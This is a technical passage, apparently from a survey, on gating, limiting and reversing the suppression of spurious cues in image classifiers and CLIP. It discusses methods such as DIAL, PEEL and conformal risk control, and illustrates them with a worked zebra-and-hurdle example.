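The presence gate did poorly on the same images because it often failed to act. Correcting every image reduced the share of VGG16's heatmap on the reflection from 46.3% to 21.1%, while the presence gate reduced it only to 38.6%. This smaller drop is about what we would expect if the gate acted on a third of the images. Its detector had been 93.4% accurate on held-out images, but those had natural reflections, while the reflections in these images were pasted in.

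*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) tested gating more thoroughly by inserting a cue into test images from all classes. The table shows VGG16's accuracy in percent.

| Images and inserted cue | Clean: original | Clean: every image corrected | Clean: gated | With cue: original | With cue: every image corrected | With cue: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black circle | 85 | 42 | 84 | 25 | 58 | 59 |
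| Digestive tract, timestamp | 97 | 78 | 97 | 67 | 88 | 89 |
| Chest X-rays, brightness | 83 | 77 | 83 | 53 | 78 | 78 |

Here the gate kept the whole benefit and removed almost all of the loss on clean images, and the same was true in ResNet-50. But a gate can only limit the harm of a suppression, not make an ineffective one work. In a vision transformer, the type of network that most of the CLIP models discussed here use to encode images, neither version had much effect. Accuracy on skin lesions with the black circle rose only from 27% to 30%.

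### What each gate does to a zebra

Suppose an engineer wants to suppress striped hurdles in a model that represents them much as it represents a zebra's stripes. The table shows when each gate would apply the suppression.

| Image | First answer | Class gate for "horse" | Presence gate | Both gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped hurdle, no horse | Horse | Suppress | Suppress | Suppress |
| Horse, no hurdle | Horse | Suppress | Leave | Leave |
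| Zebra in clear view | Zebra | Leave | Suppress | Leave |
| Zebra in an awkward pose | Horse | Suppress | Suppress | Suppress |

The presence gate fails to protect zebras because its detector also reacts to their stripes. Zebras are so rare that the detector's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this. Adding zebras to the detector's examples without hurdles would help if the network represents zebra stripes and hurdle stripes at least somewhat differently, but the engineer would have to anticipate the problem with zebras.

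The class gate protects a zebra image only if the model's first answer is "zebra". It therefore can't make a correct zebra answer wrong, and all of its collateral loss is on horse images. But if the model first calls a zebra a horse, the gate removes the stripes, which are the best evidence against that answer. This adds nothing to the measured collateral loss, because the answer was already wrong, but it makes the mistake harder to correct.

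A relevance gate has to test whether the stripes contributed to the answer "horse". If it only tests whether they affected the model's first answer, whatever it was, it will also suppress the stripes in every zebra that the model recognised by them.

CLIP users can add new classes, and a class gate handles these fairly safely because it leaves the cue alone for any class that isn't on its list. If a user adds "okapi", the model can still use the stripes. But if a user writes "pony" instead of "horse", the original problem returns unless the engineer has also listed "pony".

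Gates of this kind do not correct the error when a model misses a horse because the image has no hurdle, since there is no cue to remove.

### A gate for CLIP

*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) proposes DIAL, a gated method for CLIP. DIAL needs a collection of images and a description of the cue, such as "male" and "female", but no labels. The gate picks out images that don't fit in with the others that received the same answer.

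CLIP first classifies every image. For each class c, the method then computes a centre

$$\mu_c = (1 - w)\,\text{mean}\{e_i : \hat{y}_i = c\} + w\, t_c$$

where e_i is the embedding of image i, ŷ_i is CLIP's answer for it, t_c is the embedding of the class sentence, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The gate selects an image if the nearest centre belongs to a different class from CLIP's answer, or if a vote among the answers for its k nearest neighbours does.

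When w is 1, the centres are just the class sentences. CLIP's prediction is already the class with the nearest sentence, so the centre test can't select any images, and selection depends only on the neighbours. Yalavarthi and colleagues used this setting for two of their five datasets.

To find the cue, they use a sparse autoencoder. CLIP itself sorts the images into those that show the cue and those that don't, and each feature j gets the score

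$$S_j = (\bar{z}_j^{\,+} - \bar{z}_j^{\,-}) \times \cos(f_j,\, t_{\text{cue}})$$

The first factor is the feature's average activation on images with the cue minus its average on images without it. The second measures how closely the feature's direction f_j matches the text embedding of the cue. The method keeps the highest-scoring features until they account for a chosen share of the total score, drops those that fit poorly with the rest, and subtracts a share λ of the space they span:

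$$\hat{e}_{\text{clean}} = \hat{e} - \lambda\, QQ^{T}\hat{e}$$

Here ê is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the embedding, and QQᵀ projects onto that space. The values of λ ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

A variant called DIAL+ doesn't need a description of the cue. It switches off one feature at a time and records which ones change CLIP's answer. It then suppresses the features that most often change the answer on the images the gate selects.

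The table gives overall and worst-group accuracy in percent. In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour, and the cue is gender. FMoW contains satellite photographs in 62 classes. The results for the two medical datasets use BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images.

| Dataset and model | Original | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 84.3 / 78.9 | 85.5 / 83.5 | 85.3 / 83.4 |
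| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 81.2 / 73.4 | 86.9 / 85.2 | 86.5 / 85.2 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 68.5 / 41.4 | 71.9 / 52.8 | 68.5 / 42.3 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 83.7 / 31.9 | 82.6 / 68.7 | 82.3 / 69.2 |
| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 26.0 / 18.1 | 26.1 / 19.9 | 26.2 / 19.2 |
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 70.2 / 42.2 | 70.7 / 68.4 | 68.9 / 65.5 |
| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 61.8 / 44.8 | 61.1 / 48.3 | 61.1 / 48.3 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every row, but by very different amounts. The gain on COVID-19 X-rays is consistent with one more correct answer in a group of 29 images. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, DIAL+ had almost no effect, and an older method that changes only the text embeddings reached 60.3% in the worst group, well above DIAL. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture.

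The larger Waterbirds model also lost accuracy on some groups. Its worst group gained about 37 points while overall accuracy fell by about one point, so other groups must have lost more correct answers than the worst group gained. The paper doesn't report which groups these were. Some of the loss may come from the autoencoder, because a less faithful one lowered overall accuracy to 72.0%.

The researchers tested the gate by comparing it with applying the same suppression to every image. The gate raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 69.2% on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, and by 0.3 to 2.5 points in the other four comparisons. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the gate in all five.

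These benchmarks don't test several misleading cues in the same image. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tried other text-guided methods on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead. A simple classifier fitted to unchanged CLIP embeddings had 38.7% accuracy in its worst group. After PRISM removed cues suggested by a language model, the same kind of classifier had only 3.2%. Giving PRISM the true cues raised this to just 17.7%. The text directions for the two cues overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Yalavarthi and colleagues did not test DIAL on UrbanCars, so it is unknown whether its gate would avoid this failure.

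### Do rare genuine cases look like outliers?

DIAL's gate builds on a result by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*. They consider two equally common classes. Each image has a core feature of strength 1 that always matches its class, and a cue of strength B that matches it in a share ρ of the images. They prove that an image whose cue points to the wrong class lies closer to the other class's centre than to its own whenever

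$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

The cue only has to be slightly stronger than the core feature (B above 1.05) if it matches the class in 95% of images, but more than twice as strong (B above 2.24) if it matches in 60%. When this condition holds, distance from the centre separates images with the usual cue from images with an unusual one.

The proof uses the true classes, whereas DIAL has only CLIP's predictions. If CLIP classifies a landbird on water as a waterbird, that image helps to define the waterbird centre. It may also lie close to other images that CLIP classifies as waterbirds, and then neither test selects it. The gate can therefore miss confident mistakes, which are the most important ones to correct.

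The vote among neighbours has some support. Mertia and colleagues looked at pairs of UrbanCars images from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together. In 94.8% of these pairs, the images shared a background or an accompanying object, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. So if an image's neighbours belong to another class, a shared cue is a likely reason. But no class in UrbanCars needs either cue to be recognised. Images of a zebra and a horse may also be close together because the animals have the same shape.

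A class can fail the vote just because it is rare. DIAL mostly uses ten neighbours. If a collection contains four zebras, "zebra" can get at most four of the ten votes, even if each image counts as its own neighbour. If the other six go to "horse", the gate selects all four zebras for correction, although CLIP recognised them correctly. Four of the five datasets have only two classes, so they are a weak test of this problem.

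Zebras in awkward poses are at even greater risk. Apart from their stripes, they look like horses, so their neighbours are likely to be horses. The gate would then tend to select the zebras that CLIP can recognise only by their stripes.

Whether they survive depends on λ. In the earlier example, stripes added 2.98 to the logarithm of the odds for "zebra", and the pose subtracted 0.69. If suppression removes a share λ of the stripe evidence, what remains is

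$$2.98\,(1 - \lambda) - 0.69$$

This stays positive for the zebra when λ is below about 0.77. That range includes the 0.5 or 0.6 that DIAL used for CelebA, but not the 0.9 it used for Waterbirds.

DIAL chooses λ and its other settings automatically by making the selected images equally similar to two opposite descriptions of the cue, such as "striped" and "plain". The search favors settings that hide whether an animal has stripes, and it includes no penalty for losing correct answers.

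Unusual images therefore need a closer look before anyone suppresses a cue in them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* warns that outlying behaviour in a medical model may be valid reasoning that the model rarely uses, and recommends that experts check it. Misleading cues, in turn, don't always produce outliers. When the researchers added noise to half of the heart recordings of one condition, the affected recordings formed their own cluster but did not stand out as outliers. A misleading cue can even be so common that the images without it look unusual.

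## Rules for limiting, reversing and recalibrating a suppression

A gate determines which images to correct. The engineer still has to decide how strongly to suppress the cue in those images, when to undo the suppression, and how to readjust the model afterwards.

Papers since mid-2025 don't seem to contain a rule for reversing a suppression when it has broken too many rare cases. The nearest proposals come from related problems, such as teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions or replacing a model when its data change. Most measure average losses, so an engineer would have to adapt them to protect rare cases.

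### How strongly to suppress

One approach is to use the weakest suppression that works. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, applies it to sparse features in SDXL, a diffusion model. To remove a concept such as horses, the method trains a classifier to detect the concept in the network's activations. It then searches for the mildest setting that leaves the concept detectable in at most 5% of the held-out image patches where the classifier found it before.

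The settings run from 0, which switches the selected features off, to −50, which pushes them in the opposite direction. Even the mildest setting therefore removes everything these features contribute to other animals. The search measures only whether the concept is gone, much as DIAL chooses its strength λ by how well it hides the cue.

In the work on "none of the above" answers, Zhang sets the acceptable loss first and then intervenes as much as that limit allows. In symbols,

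$$\max_{g}\ \text{Acc}_U(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(g; f) \le \varepsilon$$

Here f is the original model and g is the altered one. Acc_U is the share of unanswerable questions that g declines to answer. L, the negative flip rate, is the share of answerable questions that f gets right and g gets wrong. The method declines to answer whenever a score falls below a threshold, and it uses the highest threshold that keeps L within the limit ε on a separate set of images. The table gives the results on 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable test questions.

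| Limit on lost answers during tuning | Correct answers lost in the test | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 54.63% |
| None allowed | 0 | 61.94% |
| 0.5% | 8 | 74.05% |
| No limit (default threshold) | 298 | 92.16% |

The limit applies to all questions together, so it doesn't protect small groups. The model lost two of the 57 answers it had only recently learned (3.5%) and six of its other correct answers (about 0.12%). Two losses are too few to establish that the rates differ. However, a loss of 0.5% of the 5,626 questions would be 28 answers, equal to half of this group. To protect zebras, an engineer would have to set a separate limit for them.

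Conformal risk control is a method for turning such a limit into a guarantee about new cases. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the general rule, which chooses a setting whose slightly inflated error on test cases stays below a limit α. For a suppression, the engineer would choose the greatest strength λ that satisfies

$$\frac{b(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where n is the number of test zebras that the original model recognised and b(λ) is the number of these that the suppression breaks. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next zebra as if it would break too. If new zebras come from the same source as the test zebras, the chance that the next recognised one breaks is at most α, averaged over all the test sets the engineer might have drawn.

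This guarantee requires that a zebra that breaks at one strength stays broken at every greater strength. The condition holds when an engineer subtracts a share λ of a fixed direction from CLIP's final image embedding. The zebra's lead over any other class j is then

$$m_j(\lambda) = m_j(0) - \lambda\, c_j$$

where c_j is the part of the lead that comes from the suppressed direction. If CLIP was right at first, every lead starts above zero. Each one changes along a straight line, so a lead that falls below zero can't recover.

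A suppression deeper in the network passes through later nonlinear layers, and its effects can be less regular. LLaVA hallucinated more often when Liu and colleagues weakened its three or five strongest hallucination components, but less often when they weakened the ten strongest.

Two methods can handle such cases. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proves guarantees that depend on how much the chosen setting's risk changes when one test case is added to or removed from the data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes Learn then Test, which tests whether each candidate setting's risk could still exceed the limit. A version that tests the settings in a fixed order works even if the risk doesn't rise steadily.

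Nobody seems to have used these methods to set the strength of a visual suppression. The closest application is in text models, where *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit how often a safety intervention acts on harmless prompts. The same calculation could limit how often a gate suppresses stripes in zebra images, with those images taking the place of the harmless prompts.

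Engineers can also choose a strength by a single score that combines benefit and harm, but this can hide the harm. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) weakens a learned set of directions in vision-language models to stop small changes in image quality from changing their answers. It scores the result by the harmonic mean of the share of changed answers it recovers and the share of stable answers it preserves. Averaged over 18 settings, its score was 2.8 points higher than the best alternative's. But a strength that recovers 70% of changed answers and preserves 80% of stable ones would score higher than one that recovers 50% and preserves 95% (75% against 66%), although it would break four times as many stable answers.

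### PEEL's stopping rule and audit

Alavi proposes rules for deciding which cues to remove and when to stop. The procedure, called PEEL, retrains an image classifier on edited images instead of switching off a pathway. An edit type is one kind of change, such as replacing the background, that should leave the right answer unchanged. PEEL works in rounds:

1. Apply each candidate edit type to held-out images, and keep the edits that an automatic validator accepts as harmless to the label.
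2. Measure how much each type changes the classifier's margin, its lead for one class over the other. Select the types that change it significantly more than irrelevant edits do, such as flipping or cropping the image.
3. Audit a sample of edits from each selected type. Discard the type if the upper confidence bound on its share of bad edits exceeds a set limit.
4. Retrain on the remaining types and begin again. Stop when no candidate changes the margin more than the irrelevant edits do.

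The audit raised worst-group accuracy from 85.6% to 98.2% on the version of Waterbirds with a misleading background and a misleading watermark. Alavi included a harmful edit type that swapped in a bird of the other class but kept the old label. All 50 audited edits of this type were bad, so the procedure rejected it. The other two types had no errors in 50 edits each, which gave an upper bound of 5.8% on their error rates. A program did all the auditing, using known labels or a second model, so the experiments don't show how well people would do it.

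PEEL measures margins because counting changed answers can miss redundant cues. In an experiment with eight artificial shortcuts, a test based on changed answers found none in three of five runs, while the margin test found all eight. A test for collateral loss can have the same problem, because a zebra may still be classified correctly after a suppression but by a much smaller margin. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which studies updates to image classifiers, notes that smaller margins make correct answers more likely to become wrong later. An engineer should therefore record the margin for each zebra as well as the answer.

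The irrelevant edits also have to resemble the real ones. In a variant that generates its own candidate edits, 10 of 30 placebo edits passed as important when the comparison used simple pixel changes. None passed when the comparison used the same operation as the candidate edit, such as swapping one land background for another.

PEEL's stopping rule does not protect a cue that a rare class depends on. PEEL keeps removing cues for as long as the classifier uses any cue on the candidate list, even if the classifier could already outweigh the remaining ones. Removing more cues than necessary can do harm, because under Alavi's additive rule each removal also takes support away from images that the cue had helped.

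The audit could in principle catch this, since removing a zebra's stripes changes evidence that the label depends on. But if one image in 1,000 shows a zebra, a random sample of 50 has a 95% chance of containing none. A suppression can therefore harm a rare class without exceeding the audit's limit, just as it can without exceeding the 4% limit that Joseph and colleagues set for each group. Auditing a separate sample for each rare class would avoid this.

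### What the certificate covers

After the last round, PEEL calculates a certificate, an upper bound on the finished classifier's error rate. With probability at least 1 − α,

$$\text{err}_Q(f) \le \widehat{\text{err}}_P(f) + \varepsilon_{n_v}^{\alpha/3} + \max_t \frac{\widehat{\Gamma}_t + \varepsilon_{n_t}^{\alpha/(3\tau)}}{1 - \bar{\delta}_t}, \qquad \varepsilon_n^{\beta} = \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2n}}$$

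The left side is the error of the classifier f on Q, which can be any mixture of ordinary images and validly edited ones. The first term on the right is the error measured on n_v ordinary labelled images. Γ̂_t is the share of accepted edits of type t that change the classifier's answer, measured on n_t edits. δ̄_t is the audit's upper bound on the share of bad edits, and τ is the number of edit types. The ε terms allow for sampling error.

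The proof assumes that whether the validator accepts a valid edit does not depend on the image's content. Otherwise the bound can fail completely. For example, if the validator accepted edits only on images that the classifier already gets wrong, the error on edited images could be 100% while the bound stayed low. The engineer also needs new images and a new audit, because reusing data used to choose the edits would make the result look too good.

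The certificate does not cover cues outside the list of edit types, combinations of several edits, or groups in which a cue's usual relation to the class is reversed. It held in all 20 cases that Alavi checked on the Waterbirds variant, but its bounds were loose, at 7.8% to 8.9% for measured errors of 1.6% to 1.8%.

It also limits only the average error. If one image in 1,000 shows a zebra, missing every zebra would add just 0.1 percentage points to that average. With α at 5%, the first ε term alone is 4.5 points for 1,000 labelled images, and shrinking it to 0.1 points would take about two million labelled images.

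### Switching a suppression off

A suppression is easiest to undo when it is applied only while the model is running. Joseph and colleagues set sparse features to zero without changing CLIP's weights, so skipping that step restores the original model exactly.

Retraining takes more preparation to reverse. After applying PURGE, the method in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, an engineer can remove the small extra weights in the language model, but can restore the module that connects the language model to the image encoder only from a copy saved beforehand.

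A saved copy also makes a partial reversal possible. PAINT, a method from 2022, was an early defence against typographic attacks, in which writing on a picture misleads CLIP. As Joseph and colleagues describe it, PAINT trains the model on artificial attacks and then interpolates between the new weights and the original ones:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{retrained}}$$

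Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully retrained one. The weights change linearly between the two, but the model's answers may not, so the engineer has to test the value of α that will be used.

Saving only part of the changed weights may not be enough to reverse a suppression. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied this in a small artificial network that used no images. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions along the same axis. The researchers kept the compressing half of the network fixed and trained the other half to stop reconstructing B.

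Afterwards, the output for B was hardly better than chance at separating inputs with B from inputs without it, with an AUROC of 0.505. Restoring the output's bias, a single saved number, raised the AUROC to 0.815. But at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

When the compressing half could also change during the suppression, restoring the bias left the output at chance (0.501). A more flexible classifier could still detect B in the compressed numbers, with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931, but the saved bias no longer fitted the rest of the network. An engineer who retrains a model should therefore save every weight that the training can change.

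Samanta and colleagues also found a repair that only appeared to work. Replacing B's suppressed score with its absolute value increased the output, but the increase was largest when only A was present. Because a model that labels every animal a zebra would detect all the zebras, a test of a restored zebra detector needs to include horses as well.

Their experiment also supports changing one output instead of the shared representation. Removing B's direction from the four compressed numbers more than doubled the average error on A, while suppressing B at its own output left that error unchanged. With CLIP, an engineer could similarly remove the stripe direction from the embedding of the "horse" sentence and leave the image embedding unchanged. Stripes would no longer count towards the "horse" score but would still count towards the "zebra" score. The correction would not cover any related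 class that a user adds later, such as "pony".

### When to go back

For models already in use, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, define explicit triggers. Their system replaces a model when the data it works on change over time. It sends a fifth of the incoming cases to the new model, and later all of them, while the old model processes the same cases for comparison. It returns to the old model under any of these conditions:

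- The new model's accuracy is lower by more than a set margin.
- The incoming data appear to be corrupted.
- The new model does worse than always giving the most common answer.

To replace the old model permanently, the new one must also pass a test that uses only the cases in which exactly one of the two is right:

$$z = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}}}} \ge 1$$

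where n_new counts the cases that only the new model gets right and n_old those that only the old model gets right. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the suppression corrected 40 answers and broke eight, all of them zebras. The test gives z = 4.6 for the whole set, a clear pass, but −2.8 for the zebras. Sadeghian and colleagues apply it to all cases together, but running it separately for each cell would catch the loss.

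Waiting for rare cases to arrive would also be slow. If one image in 1,000 shows a zebra and the old model recognises 90% of zebras, about 78,000 images would have to arrive before the first stage had compared the models on the 14 recognised zebras needed for a quick check. A stored collection of zebra photographs allows the same check before release.

The researchers tested the system on 13 data streams, with mixed results. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for a single wrong prediction, removing the staged comparison, and with it the ability to revert, improved the overall score on 11 of the streams. That score counts every correct prediction equally, so protecting a rare class barely raises it.

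In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that requests labels for a random sample of recent images and calculates an upper confidence bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds a limit, the system withholds some answers or passes them to a person, and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier model. On a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, using the bound reduced violations of the safety limit from seven to zero, and the lowest worst-group accuracy over the stream rose from 78% to 81%.

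This is probably the closest existing rule to a rule based on rare cases, because the controller can sample each part of the data separately, so zebras could have their own bound. However, the limit in the experiments was a total error rate of 20%. To judge a suppression, the engineer needs to count only the errors that the original model would not have made, since it may also have had difficulty with zebras.

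Without labels, it is hard to tell which answers have become wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared possible warning signs in text models, including changes in an answer's probability between the old and new versions. How well these signs worked depended mainly on the task. A drop in confidence may therefore justify checking a zebra image, but it can't replace a label.

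Restoring the old model does not undo everything that happened while the suppressed one was in use. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the recovery procedure in advance and identifying irreversible effects. If a wildlife survey has already used the suppressed model to label its photographs, restoring the old model won't correct the count of zebras. The survey would have to keep the photographs so that it could classify them again.

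### Readjusting the rest of the model

An engineer who keeps a suppression can retrain the model's last layer to rely more on the remaining evidence, but this works only if the network still encodes that evidence. Alavi retrained just the last layer of a classifier on edited Waterbirds images and reached 95.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 98.2% after retraining the whole network. That network had already learned about birds and many other objects from ImageNet. In the experiment with cats and dogs, where the network was trained only on images full of shortcuts, retraining the last layer reached 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for the whole network.

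Logit adjustment is a simpler correction that adds a constant to each class's score to compensate for how rare the class was in training. Alavi's analysis explains why rare classes might need it. When a linear classifier learns from two classes and one has a share π of the images, that class starts with a handicap of

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If horses outnumber zebras 20 to 1, the logarithm of the prior odds for "zebra" is −3.0. In the earlier example, visible stripes added 2.98, which almost cancels this deficit. Suppressing the stripes leaves little to offset it.

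Alavi's experiments showed the effect of class size. Without the smaller class's handicap, the theory predicted that a classifier with both Waterbirds cues covered would tolerate bad edits in up to 50% of its training images. Accounting for the smaller class's actual share, 21%, lowered the predicted limit to 21%. In the experiment, the classifier gave only the more common answer once about 20% of the edits were bad. Alavi used the handicap to explain this failure but did not correct the scores for it.

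Adding the constant back can't replace the lost stripes. In the awkward pose, with equal numbers of horses and zebras, the suppressed classifier gives every animal a score of −0.69 for "zebra". Adding 0.7 would recover all the zebras in that pose but misclassify all the horses, so the adjustment only moves the errors from one class to the other. Zero-shot CLIP also has no handicap of this exact form, because nobody trained it on the user's list of classes. An engineer would have to choose the constant using labelled images.

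### A worked acceptance rule

The following rule combines several of these proposals as an illustration. It is not a published method, and the counts are invented. An engineer wants to suppress striped hurdles and has 200 zebra photographs that the original model recognises and that were not used to find the pathway. Before testing, the engineer decides that the suppression may stop the model from recognising at most 5% of such photographs, and lists the suppression strengths to try, from weakest to strongest.

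At each strength, the engineer counts the broken zebras, b, and calculates the exact 95% upper bound u on the true share, which solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{b} \binom{200}{k}\, u^k (1-u)^{200-k} = 0.05$$

The left side is the probability of seeing b or fewer broken zebras if the true share is u. The engineer moves on to the next strength only if the bound is at most 5%.

| Strength | Zebras broken | Upper bound | Action |
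|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.5% | Try the next strength |
| 0.50 | 3 | 3.8% | Try the next strength |
| 0.75 | 9 | 7.7% | Stop and use 0.50 |

With 200 zebra photographs, a strength passes if it breaks no more than four. The fixed order makes it safe to test several strengths on the same photographs, because the engineer can accept a harmful strength only if the first harmful one on the list passes. The chance of that is at most 5%.

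Conformal risk control would allow a strength of 0.75, because (9 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just under 5%. It limits the loss on average over possible test sets, whereas the exact bound gives 95% confidence in the strength the engineer chose. The exact bound is stricter and seems more suitable when one suppression will stay in use for a long time.

If other rare classes also depend on stripes, each should be tested on its own photographs, and a strength should be accepted only if it passes the test for every class. This needs no correction for the number of classes, because a harmful strength could be accepted only if it passed the test for a class it harms. The engineer also has to check that the chosen strength corrects enough hurdle mistakes to be worth using.

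If the suppression fails the test even at its weakest strength, it stays off. When the result is close, such as five zebra photographs broken by the suppression and a bound of 5.2%, the engineer can repeat the test on a new set of photographs whose size is fixed in advance. Adding photographs to the old set until the bound drops below 5% would make the bound invalid. When the loss is clearly too large, the engineer needs a better estimate of the hurdle direction or a gate that keeps the suppression from acting on zebras, and then has to test the revised version.

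After release, the engineer keeps the original weights and repeats the test with new zebra photographs whenever the model, the cameras or the list of classes changes. If the bound exceeds 5%, the engineer switches the suppression off until a revised version passes. Continuous checking would require a bound that stays valid however often the engineer looks at it, like the one Lamaakal and colleagues use.
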